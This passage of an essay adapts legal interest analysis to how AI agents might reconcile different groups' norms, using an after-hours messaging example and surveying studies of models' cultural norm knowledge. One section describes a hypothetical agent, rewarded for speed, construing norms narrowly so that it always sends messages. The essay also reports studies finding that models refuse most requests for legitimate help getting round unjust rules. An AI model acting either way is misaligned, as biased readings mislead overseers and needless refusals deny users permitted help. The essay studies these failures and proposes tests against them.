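An AI system that handles photographs and messages for many groups must constantly make assumptions about their norms, usually with no member watching. Interest analysis would give it an orderly way to make them. No published work seems to apply the method to the behaviour of AI systems, so this use extends it by analogy. The nearest literature is legal and concerns which country's rules an AI system should follow.

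### Whose law an AI system should follow

Researchers use the term "legal alignment" for designing AI systems to act according to legal rules, principles and methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. In the simplest version, a system follows the rules that would bind a person doing the same job. For example, an AI agent that markets a product would avoid fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law applies to software.

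The job may involve several countries, which raises a choice-of-law problem. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the system could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects are. They mention legislators, courts, developers and users as possible decision-makers, but expect that in practice the system itself will determine the jurisdiction for each decision. It could use location data, contracts that name a governing law, and regularly updated databases of each country's rules.

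Most of these candidates are what Currie would call contacts. Choosing the law of the server's location would be a place-of-event rule with an even weaker link to anyone's purposes, since a company may put its servers wherever electricity is cheap. The location of the people affected comes closest to identifying an interest, but the system would still need to know whom each rule protects. Kolt and colleagues suggest relying on "established principles of conflict of laws", which doesn't settle the question, because American courts alone follow several incompatible sets of principles.

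*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that an AI system must separate the question of which court has authority to hear a case from the question of which country's law governs it. Courts traditionally settle their own authority first. An assistant deciding whether to send a message has no equivalent step, because nobody has given it authority over the people on the other side. That is a good reason to treat its conclusions about their norms as provisional.

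In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) discusses the related problem of orientation, meaning whose objectives and values the system should look to. If a user asks ChatGPT to book a hotel room, the law governing agents would orient it mainly towards the user, so it should not choose a worse room that earns its developer a higher commission. The law also protects outsiders, so ChatGPT could not blackmail the hotelier for a discount. An assistant can therefore use orientation to determine whom it works for, but not which group's norm covers a stranger who receives its message.

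In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment* (2026), an interview in The Regulatory Review, Boeglin argues that legal alignment "naturally incorporates the diversity of value systems around the world", while many rival approaches would apply the same way everywhere. He accepts that a developer might reasonably decline to align its systems to the laws of a jurisdiction whose values it could not endorse, as some technology companies already refuse to offer their products in particular countries. Such a refusal resembles the old public-policy exception and, like it, makes outcomes less predictable. It also works only for territories, because a developer can withdraw from a country but not from a congregation whose members live among everyone else.

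### What the developers' documents ask for

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version told models to "respect social norms and applicable law". *On OpenAI's Model Spec* shows that this instruction was part of the objective of reflecting well on OpenAI, so norms mattered partly because breaking them would embarrass the company. In the October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025), OpenAI committed to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws.

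OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement, which names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also changes the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, which could be relevant to norms because a late message to a third person is arguably a side effect of the user's request.

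The constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models lists, in no particular order, values that Claude has to weigh, including privacy, the rule of law and legitimate authority, people's autonomy, and equal treatment. The norms of particular groups are not on the list, although several entries could cover them. Amanda Askell of Anthropic says in Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that "there is a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", and gives the wish to be respected as an example. She is probably right, but people who agree on respect can still disagree about what it requires. One team may show it by leaving colleagues alone after work, and another by never keeping them waiting.

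Anthropic also hopes that people "across ethical traditions" will recognise Claude as "culturally savvy" (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). This describes a good result but not how to reach it. Anthropic more usefully points out that because many people send Claude similar messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Baxter likewise wanted judges to compare impairments across a class of cases.

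### The steps

Currie's method needs two changes before an AI system can use it. His judge starts from forum law and falls back on it, but a system that serves many groups has no forum law. His judge may also stop after finding that the forum has an interest, whereas the system has to examine both norms to find out what kind of clash it faces. The adapted procedure has seven steps:

1. Rule out any action that the law or the system's fixed limits forbid. The later steps choose only among the actions that remain.
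2. State both norms and check that they differ about this action. A permission counts as a norm too. Wynn and colleagues observe that it is as much a norm that people may choose their own books as that they must not read blasphemous ones.
3. List the people the action affects, including bystanders, and the groups to which each belongs.
4. For each norm, list the purposes that fit the evidence, starting with what members say, and whom each purpose concerns.
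5. Ask whether the action would set back any of those purposes in this case. If a serious reading of a norm gives its group an interest, count the interest.
6. If only one group has an interest, follow its norm. If neither has, go by ordinary duties to the people affected and the user's wishes. If both have, look for an action that serves both purposes, and otherwise follow the norm whose purpose would suffer more if the system set it aside.
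7. Tell the people affected which purpose the system assumed, and revise the assumption if members object.

Courts would find this order familiar because, under *Tentative Draft No. 3* (2022) of the Third Restatement, they also compare the laws before ranking them. The fifth step follows the cautious version of interest analysis.

The procedure works best as a default when the user has given no instruction. If the user says to send the message anyway, the assistant can mention the recipient's norm and then, if the matter is harmless, do as the user asks. A secretary might do the same when asked to call a colleague who dislikes evening calls. The assistant need not repeat all seven steps for every message. Once it has worked out how two groups' norms fit together, it can store the result as a rule and reconsider it when the facts change or somebody complains.

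### A message at eight in the evening

Suppose members of group A send no work messages after 18:00, to protect one another's evenings. Members of group B answer requests the same day, so that they don't keep one another waiting. At 20:00 an AI agent needs a fact from one person to answer another. In the table, "A/B" means that the person the agent would message belongs to A and the person waiting belongs to B. Each messaging platform belongs to one of the groups, and a place-of-event rule would apply that group's norm.

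| Messaged/waiting | Platform | Groups with an interest | Kind of clash | Under the platform's norm | Under the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/A | B's | A only | False conflict | Send, which disturbs an A member and spares no B member a wait | Wait until morning |
| B/B | A's | B only | False conflict | Wait, which delays a B member and protects nobody's evening in A | Send now |
| A/B | Either | Both | True conflict | Depends on the platform | Usually wait, and give a partial answer tonight |
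| B/A | Either | Neither | Unprovided for | Depends on the platform | Neither norm decides |

The agent can settle the first two cases without deciding whether free evenings matter more than quick answers.

In the A/B case, the agent has to compare how much following each norm would harm the other norm's purpose. Suppose the A member is the only person who knows the budget, and B's members ask 20 questions a week that need his help. Fifteen arrive early enough for him to answer by 18:00, and five arrive later, one each working day. If the agent follows A's norm for the late questions, B's members still get 15 answers on the same day and the other five the next morning. If it follows B's norm, he gets a work message every working evening, and A's norm no longer protects him. Following B's norm would therefore do more harm, so the agent should wait until morning.

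Different figures could reverse the result. If late questions came once a month and each delay made a B member lose a day's work, waiting would harm B's purpose more than late messages would harm A's. Questions that lose their value overnight are a separate class. A B member whose train leaves at six in the morning needs the platform number tonight, and an answer the next day would defeat B's purpose completely. If such questions are rare, sending them at night does little harm to A's purpose.

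The agent can also reduce the loss on the side that gives way, as the California court did in the recorded phone calls case. Here it can tell the B member this evening what it already knows and when the rest will come. It can write its question to the A member now and have the platform deliver it at eight the next morning. Sending the question silently at 20:00 would be a weaker compromise, because someone who checks their inbox after dinner would still find work there.

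In the B/A case, the B member being messaged has no norm protecting his evening, and the A member waiting for an answer belongs to a group that doesn't expect one the same day. The agent still needs a good enough reason to disturb the B member, because most people prefer not to receive trivial work messages at night, whatever their group expects. It should consider how badly the A member needs the answer and whether the B member is likely to be free.

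Suppose A's norm has a second purpose, to keep a shared channel quiet in the evening for A's members who read it. In the B/B case, a question posted there would disturb them even though both parties belong to B. Both groups then have an interest, so the false conflict becomes a true one. The agent can avoid it by messaging the B member directly, which keeps the channel quiet and gets the answer tonight. If the platform has no direct messages, the agent must compare the disturbance to everyone in the channel with one person's delay. The second purpose also changes the B/A case, where A would be the only group with an interest if the agent used the channel. An agent that found only the first purpose would misclassify both cases.

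### Methods that rank or suspend norms

Computer scientists have instead written clashing norms in formal terms and given the machine a rule for choosing between them. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) defines two norms as conflicting when they share application grounds but give inconsistent verdicts, for example when one forbids what the other requires. It distinguishes three kinds of conflict by how the behaviours relate. The evening norms would be an intersecting conflict, because a late message that helps to answer a request falls under both what A forbids and what B requires. Existing approaches then apply heuristics repeatedly until they reach a conflict-free set of norms.

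*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) surveys tools for choosing between conflicting norms, including explicit rules about which law has priority, voting, and defeasible logics, in which a higher-priority rule defeats a lower-priority one. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) first assumes that an agent has to drop one of its conflicting norms permanently, and works out which one. It later considers agents that can ignore a norm for a time.

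Any fixed ranking of the two evening norms gives a bad result in one of the false conflicts. If A's norm always ranks higher, the agent makes a B member wait overnight although the message would disturb nobody in A. If B's norm always ranks higher, the agent interrupts an A member's evening for another A member, whose group doesn't expect a same-day answer. Suspending a norm temporarily can avoid both results, but the agent needs a reason to suspend it in one case and not in another, which interest analysis can supply.

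The two approaches can also work together. Once someone has established that A's norm covers only messages to A's members, a programmer can write that limit into the norm's application grounds, and the B/B case will no longer meet the formal definition of a conflict. Ranking is then needed only for the true conflicts. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) explains why these remain difficult. An agent belongs to a single system of norms only in an ideal case. Each system generally has rules for settling its internal conflicts, but A's rule that emergencies override quiet evenings does not rank A's norms against B's.

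One clear advantage of the formal methods is that anyone can inspect a ranking in advance and predict what the agent will do. An agent that reasons about purposes is harder to predict, and its reasoning may contain a hidden bias.

### Explaining norms away

The main danger of the procedure is that a system could use it to get rid of norms that stand in the way of outcomes its training favours. Suppose developers have rewarded an agent mainly for finishing tasks quickly. It might read A's norm as concerning only phones that ring, so a silent message doesn't break it. It might also read B's norm as requiring a complete answer, so a partial one isn't enough. Each reading is plausible on its own, but together they mean that the agent always sends the message. Vázquez and Bogue's complaint about purposive judges applies here, because whoever describes a norm's purpose largely controls its reach.

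An agent also works without most of the checks on a judge, and the A member may not learn how it read the norms until his phone lights up. A system that serves thousands of teams may repeat the same misreading in all of them. Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. Informal norms may be even more vulnerable, because they last only as long as people enforce them.

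Following every norm to the letter would not solve the problem. In the A/B case the agent can't follow both norms, and in the B/B case it would keep someone waiting for no one's benefit. *The State Whose Law Is Selected* argues that a court can offend a state's policies by applying that state's law, and A's members might similarly be embarrassed to learn that outsiders wait overnight because of their norm. The procedure can also extend a norm, as the shared channel shows. The sensible response is therefore to make biased readings harder to produce and easier to notice.

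The most direct safeguard is to ask members of the group whose norm the agent may set aside. Brilmayer and Seidell argue in *Jurisdictional Realism* that choosing between two states' laws differs from ordinary interpretation because it involves two or more independent voices. It follows that asking only the user isn't enough, since a user from B can't say what A's norm is for. According to Boeglin, ChatGPT asks its user before taking consequential actions, but he thinks that real-time input from users will not always be available.

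Questions can cause problems too. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs, and a question to the A member at 20:00 would itself break A's norm. The agent should ask once, during the day, and remember the answer. Whether one member's consent is enough depends on the norm's purpose. If A's norm protects each member's own evening, a member can waive it for himself. If it is meant to stop members from feeling that they must always be available, one eager member's consent is poor evidence that the norm can be set aside, much as Mrs Pratt's willingness to sign didn't settle whether Massachusetts should protect her.

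If the agent states the purpose it assumes a norm serves, people can correct it. The agent could tell the B member that it is holding the question until morning because it assumes A's norm is meant to protect A members' evenings. Someone who knows A better might reply that the norm exists only because the office used to lock its doors at six. Kolt and colleagues make a similar case for reason-giving in law, where it partly makes up for the public's limited ability to oversee officials as they act. They also caution that current techniques for explaining AI systems often fail to capture the real reasons for an output, so the purpose the agent states may not be what led it to act.

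Two further checks work even if the agent isn't honest about its reasons. A tester can reverse the norms, as Cavers reversed the two states' laws, and see whether the agent interprets them the same way. If it interprets the evening norm narrowly when that lets it finish a task, it should interpret the norm just as narrowly when that delays one. A developer can also count how often each group's norm gives way. A group that nearly always loses may have less at stake in its cases, so the count isn't proof of bias, but it is a reason to review those cases.

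### Valid law

This method does not set aside valid law. Suppose a country forbids employers to contact their staff after 18:00, and a B member works there. The agent has no authority to conclude that the law serves no purpose in his case because the legislature wanted to protect people who value their evenings and he does not value his. If the law covers him, the first step rules out the message, whatever either group expects.

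Judges may limit a statute's reach because the legal system gives them that task and lets others review how they do it. Even judges have less freedom than Currie's method might suggest, since under *Tentative Draft No. 3* a court follows a local statute that identifies which law has priority, subject to constitutional limits. An AI agent has not been given that task. If the laws of two countries seem to require opposite things, the agent should look for a way to comply with both. If there is none, it should refer the question to someone who can get legal advice or a ruling, rather than decide for itself which legislature had an interest.

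A harder question is whether an AI system should obey a monstrous law. Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Such a system refuses because of the law's content, and it should say so openly. If it claimed instead that the law was never meant to cover the case, it would hide the refusal from the people who need to judge it.

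## How well AI systems tell what a norm is for and whom it covers

The agent in the evening-message example has to do several things that a judge does with the help of lawyers and written opinions. It has to apply a rule according to its purpose when the wording suggests a different result. It also has to know each group's norm and whom it covers, describe the norm's purpose as members would, and give the same description whoever benefits. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly with the norms of whole countries, but nobody seems to have tested them together on a clash between two groups.

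### Letter and spirit

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) revisits the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. An ambulance on its way to a heart attack violates the rule's wording but probably not its purpose. Psychologists study such cases by varying wording and purpose separately. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A well-behaved service dog violates only the wording of that rule, while a squawking parrot violates only its purpose.

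Researchers asked 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) to rate on a seven-point scale whether a visitor had broken a rule. The rule's wording and its purpose both affected the ratings of the people and of every model. The models might have been repeating published answers, so the researchers also wrote matching cases that were not online when the models' training data ended. In the new cases, people unexpectedly relied slightly less on the wording, and so did all four models. A model that had only memorised the old answers would probably not have shown the same shift.

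Newer and cheaper models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, behaved similarly even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the scale. Across these variations, the median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91. In an experiment with models available by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, increasing the reasoning effort changed little. In the small sample of written reasoning that the researchers examined, the models mostly argued from the rule's wording, even in cases that broke only its purpose. A model's answer can therefore reflect a purpose that its written reasoning never mentions.

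These cases test only part of what interest analysis requires. Each one stated the rule's purpose, and nobody disputed it. The cases also varied what people did, but not which group they belonged to. A model that exempts the service dog from the ban has not shown that it could work out the reason for the ban itself, or tell whom a rule protects when the people come from two groups.

Models also don't always act on what they recognise. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) tested models with requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. Models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests, even when helping posed no separate safety problem. In 57.5 per cent of cases they discussed the reason for breaking the rule but still declined to help. Developers have good grounds for making models wary of such requests, so this tendency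 may be weaker in an agent that only decides when to send a message. If it carried over, the agent would make one B member wait overnight to reach another, even though it could explain that A's norm protects neither of them.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the step from a purpose to an action. The researchers wrote 9,261 scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries, and in some of them gave three small open models only a relevant value, such as the importance of not offending others. When the models chose between two actions, they picked the one that fitted the country's norm 82 to 94 per cent of the time. When they wrote their own advice, as an agent usually has to, it fitted the norm only 61 to 75 per cent of the time.

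### Knowing a norm and its limits

In NormAd, a 2024 test that researchers still use, models read short stories about etiquette in 75 countries and judge whether someone behaved acceptably. The models may receive the country's name, a general value or the explicit norm. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that naming the country improved a small Llama model's performance but reduced GPT-5's.

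Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested whether models know how much societies differ, which yes-or-no answers can't show. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, made by placing 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. Their estimates of which societies were stricter correlated only weakly with the survey, at 0.23 to 0.33.

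The models' estimates were much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about norms when they find breaking them vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. The survey's participants were mostly students, but asking specifically about students barely improved GPT-5's estimates.

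AI systems do better within one society. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared a model's errors with each person's on the same scenarios, and the model usually came closer to the average opinion. So an agent may predict the norms of its default society well and still fail to detect that another group's norm differs. It would then miss the clash at the second step of the procedure, before considering the purpose of either norm.

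A user's false statement about a norm can also override what a model knows. In one of Arif and colleagues' scenarios, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present. Hosts there customarily open presents later, but the researchers told the models that Indonesians open them immediately. Across all the scenarios, such false statements cut the share of advice that fitted the real norm from between 58 and 75 per cent to between 16 and 43 per cent. When the researchers blocked the false statement inside two of the models, most of the correct answers returned, so those models still had the knowledge. Training on examples of false norms raised the share to between 85 and 93 per cent. The three models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may resist false statements better. This is a risk for interest analysis because a B member who wants an answer tonight may tell the agent that nobody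 in A really minds.

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models know whom a norm covers. The researchers collected 3,323 norms and labelled each as universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to a culture, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. When 21 models had to label one norm at a time, they rarely called a specific norm universal, but GPT-4.1 called 70 per cent of the universal norms specific. When asked about one country at a time, nearly all the models recognised universal norms, but some tied up to a third of the specific norms to a country other than the one on record.

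The second result probably overstates the error, because the benchmark records one source country for each specific norm, yet neighbouring countries share many customs. People in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, for example, so the scoring would mark a model wrong for correctly tying the Chinese norm to Japan as well.

Liang and colleagues also gave the models 5,671 plausible statements that misstated a norm's scope, without flagging the error. Excluding one model that refused the task, the models accepted the mistake or added another in 29 to 51 per cent of cases. The rate was 40 to 42 per cent for the six models that labelled at least 97 per cent of norms correctly. The exact rates deserve some caution because GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and judged the replies, but the gap between labelling and advising is still large and matches what Arif and colleagues found.

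Even a perfect score would not show that a system can tell whom a norm covers or protects, which Currie's method requires. A norm labelled "specific to Japan" may cover everybody in Japan, Japanese people wherever they are, or only hosts receiving guests. The villagers' norm of feeding travellers is specific to the village, but it protects outsiders.

### Describing a purpose as members would

If an agent can't ask members what their norm is for, it has to speak for them. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from members of a group, outsiders imitating members, and models told to answer as members, using 3,200 people and 16 identities in the United States. On what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons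 for people with impaired vision, and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 remarked that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because online text tends to mention an identity when outsiders are discussing it. They tested four models, including GPT-4, in the summer of 2023, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

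*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models write interviews with local people in ten countries, and another model judged whether the interviewer sounded like an insider. The interviewer sounded like an outsider in 5 to 21 per cent of scripts set in the United States and in 73 to 94 per cent of those set in Papua New Guinea. An outsider's tone doesn't prove that the content is wrong, and four of the five models were small. The choice of words is more worrying for interest analysis, because an agent that explains a norm as "tradition" hasn't identified whom the norm protects. Scripts about the United States featured individualism and inclusion, while those about China featured piety and lanterns.

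Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models greatly exaggerate how much group membership shapes people's views. In an American survey, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60 to 69 per cent among simulated respondents. Eriksson and colleagues found instead that models understate the differences between societies.

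Both can be true if models make the members of each group too much alike. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 2 points on average, and opinions within each group have a standard deviation of 3. Membership then explains 10 per cent of the variation (1 out of 1 + 9). If a model halves the gap to 1 point but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.4, membership explains 61 per cent (0.25 out of 0.25 + 0.16), even though the gap is smaller. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites separate evidence of such shrinking, from a large study in which simulated people varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 measures.

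Members of a group often disagree about their own norms. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries whether someone should follow a local norm or a personal preference. Participants agreed least when they judged situations in their own country. The AI models tested could match the majority's choice, but the correlation between their uncertainty and people's was at most 0.24. An agent that confidently reports a single purpose for community A's norm may therefore be giving an outsider's account that misses disagreement within A.

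A model can also go wrong by making a norm too general. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), models infer norms from repeated simulated encounters. For Japan, one small model inferred that respecting the host's pace matters more than taking the initiative. The documented norm was that the host commonly gives a short welcome speech before discussing business. The model's version sounds like a statement of the norm's purpose and may be correct, but it would cover many situations that the documented norm doesn't.

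One remedy is to ask members about specific cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* proposes that when people endorse a general principle, a model should generate examples of its application and let them mark the ones that match what they meant. A member of A who can't say what the evening norm is for can still say whether a silent message, or one between two B members, would bother her. The proposal was untested when the paper appeared.

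### The same answer for either side

Models seem to have default tendencies when they interpret rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models decide whether scenarios complied with 56 rules for AI behaviour. Without instructions on how to interpret the rules, most models tended to read them broadly, but this varied by model and rule.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) used 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and found that models judged a rule broken less often when they saw it among all the others than when they saw it alone. An agent given a long list of groups' norms might therefore find fewer breaches of A's norm than it would if given only that norm. The language of the question can also matter, according to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), because chatbots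 use it to guess which country's institutions the user means.

Sympathy may shift the answer further. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), extra context moved most models towards breaking a moral rule. Emotional details and relationships had this effect too, though usually less than good consequences did. Some of these changes are reasonable, since a B member who will miss a train has more at stake than one who merely writes a more moving message.

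None of these studies swaps the user from one group to the other and checks whether the model then describes the norm's purpose differently. The results on false norms make such a change likely.

### Moving the people and keeping the norms

The missing experiment would hold two groups' norms fixed and vary who belongs to which group. Borah and colleagues come closest, with scenarios that keep the local norm and the situation the same but vary whether the visitor comes from the host's own country, a nearby one or a distant one. But each scenario sets one community's norm against someone's personal preference, not against another community's norm. *CrossLex* (2026) keeps the facts of a legal dispute fixed and changes the governing law between China, California and Germany. It tests whether models apply the law they have to use, not whether they can tell which law should govern. Kolt and colleagues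 call for tests of how accurately systems determine the relevant jurisdiction.

The evening messages would suit the experiment. The researchers would invent groups A and B, so that no model could rely on remembered facts about them, and would word each norm the same way throughout. They would vary five things: the group of the person the agent would message, the group of the person waiting, the platform's owner, the purpose of A's norm, and whether an A or a B manager instructs the agent. With two options for each, that makes 32 versions.

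If the researchers varied only the people, an agent that simply followed the recipient's norm would give the expected answer in the cases A/A, B/B and A/B without considering any purpose. They therefore also have to change the purpose while keeping the people and the wording the same. In the last column below, A's norm exists only to keep a shared channel quiet, and the agent can send a private message.

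| How the agent decides | A/A | B/B | A/B | A/B, with the channel purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the platform's norm | Depends on the platform | Depends on the platform | Depends on the platform | Depends on the platform |
| By A's norm, always | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| By the norm of the person it would message | Wait | Send | Wait | Wait |
| By the norm of the person waiting | Wait | Send | Send | Send |
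| By the norms' purposes | Wait | Send | Usually wait | Send |

Only an agent that uses the norms' purposes will both treat A/A and B/B differently and switch from waiting to sending between the last two columns. It should also give the same answers whichever manager instructs it. If it reads A's norm narrowly for B's manager and broadly for A's, the experiment will show that it is explaining norms away. The researchers should record what the agent sends, because the studies of labelling and advice show that classifying a norm correctly guarantees little about how an agent will act.

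A second round would replace the stated purpose with remarks by A's members, some of whom disagree with each other. A good agent would notice that the remarks support more than one purpose and count an interest for A if any serious reading gives it one. A third round would use real groups, with members of both groups supplying the purposes and judging the results. The answers in the table come from interest analysis itself, so the first two rounds can show only whether an agent applies the method. The third is needed to find out whether the members accept the results.

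Real groups may also expect different things from a machine than from a colleague. *Cultural Compass* (2026) cites research in which people relaxed norms such as reciprocity when dealing with AI agents, though how much they did so varied between cultures. A's members might mind an automatic message at 20:00 either more or less than a personal one.

### How many clashes are false

Nobody seems to have counted how many clashes between community norms are false conflicts. Six of the fourteen mixed versions of Mrs Pratt's case were false conflicts, but that number comes from weighting every combination of homes and places equally. Court records are not much better evidence, since California's judges began to find true conflicts only when they adopted a test for settling them.

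A useful count of false conflicts would start from a random sample of actions by AI agents that affect somebody from another group, whether or not anybody complained. People from both groups, rather than the agent, would look for clashing norms in each case, because a system that underestimates differences between groups would miss some clashes. Members would then list the purposes they think their norm serves, without knowing who gave the agent its instructions. Researchers would call a conflict false only if just one group had an interest under every serious reading of the norms' purposes.

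Clashes that users bring to an assistant are a poor substitute for that sample, because people settle easy cases themselves and ask about the ones that trouble them. Suppose 1,000 clashes arise among office teams, 700 of them false conflicts and 300 true. If people ask an assistant about 10 per cent of the false conflicts and 60 per cent of the true ones, it receives 70 false conflicts and 180 true ones. Only 28 per cent of its cases are false conflicts, compared with 70 per cent for an agent that sends all the teams' messages.

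The mixture of true and false conflicts also affects how reliable a "false conflict" label is. Suppose the same system recognises 90 per cent of false conflicts but mistakes 20 per cent of true ones for false. As the teams' messenger, it labels 690 conflicts false and is wrong about 60 of them, or 9 per cent. As the adviser, it labels 99 false and is wrong about 36, or 36 per cent. A developer who tested the system only on ordinary messages would badly overestimate its reliability on the questions people ask the adviser.

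Other distortions have the opposite effect. A user usually describes a clash from one side and may leave out what the other group has at stake, which makes true conflicts look false. The people an agent writes to may never use it, and in that case their objections don't reach the researchers counting conflicts. A single clash, such as the one over evening messages, may also recur thousands of times in one company, so researchers should report both the number of messages and the number of distinct pairs of norms.

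To support the word "many", a study would have to find false conflicts in a large share of such a sample, preferably more than half, even on the cautious reading. It should also report what was at stake, because a method that removes a thousand trivial clashes but leaves ten serious ones is less useful than the count suggests. The share will probably differ between settings. Office norms mostly protect somebody's time, so it is fairly easy to see whose. A result from offices would not carry over to religious congregations, where members may believe that a norm binds everyone.
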